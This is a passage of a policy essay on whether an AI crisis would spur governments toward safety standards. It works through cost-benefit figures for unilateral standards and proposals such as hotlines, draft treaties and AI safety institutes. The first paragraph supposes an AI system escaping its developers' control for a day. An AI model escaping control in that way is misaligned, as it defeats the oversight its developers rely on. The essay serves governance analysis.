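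A warning sign from AI may be harder to interpret than the ozone hole, which came back every spring and could be measured by scientists from any country. If an AI system escaped its developers' control for a day, the company could correct the fault and announce that the problem was solved. Other developers could say that their systems worked differently. People would disagree about whether the escape was the first sign of a catastrophe or an ordinary accident.

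Even a clear warning might not make acting alone worthwhile. In the low case for American standards in step five, the total risk is 1 percent, displacement is 90 percent, and the standards bring $170 billion in benefits for $1 trillion in costs. If a crisis convinced officials that the risk was really 5 percent, the benefits would rise to $850 billion, still less than the cost. If the same crisis also made the rival more careful, so that displacement fell to 60 percent, the benefits would quadruple to $3.4 trillion, so the effect on the rival matters almost as much as the effect on the government's estimate of the risk.

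A crisis could also push displacement up. If one country were attacked by another's AI system, its leaders might decide they needed stronger AI as soon as possible. A government eager to be seen acting might choose a policy, like the monthly limit in Gan's simulation, that slowed only its own developers at the worst moment. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning.

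They find that governments respond better when institutions and technical expertise already exist, and the ozone case supports this finding. When the hole appeared, governments had already been discussing limits for several years, and in 1985 had agreed on a general convention that they could add a protocol to. The Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, so members could tighten the limits as the evidence improved.

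For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues propose agreed limits on unacceptable risks, hotlines between capitals, draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, and public AI safety institutes with the authority to act in an emergency. Most of these measures would cost far less than halting development. They would also give officials better estimates of the risk and of a rival's likely response, which is the information they would need most in the first days of a crisis.
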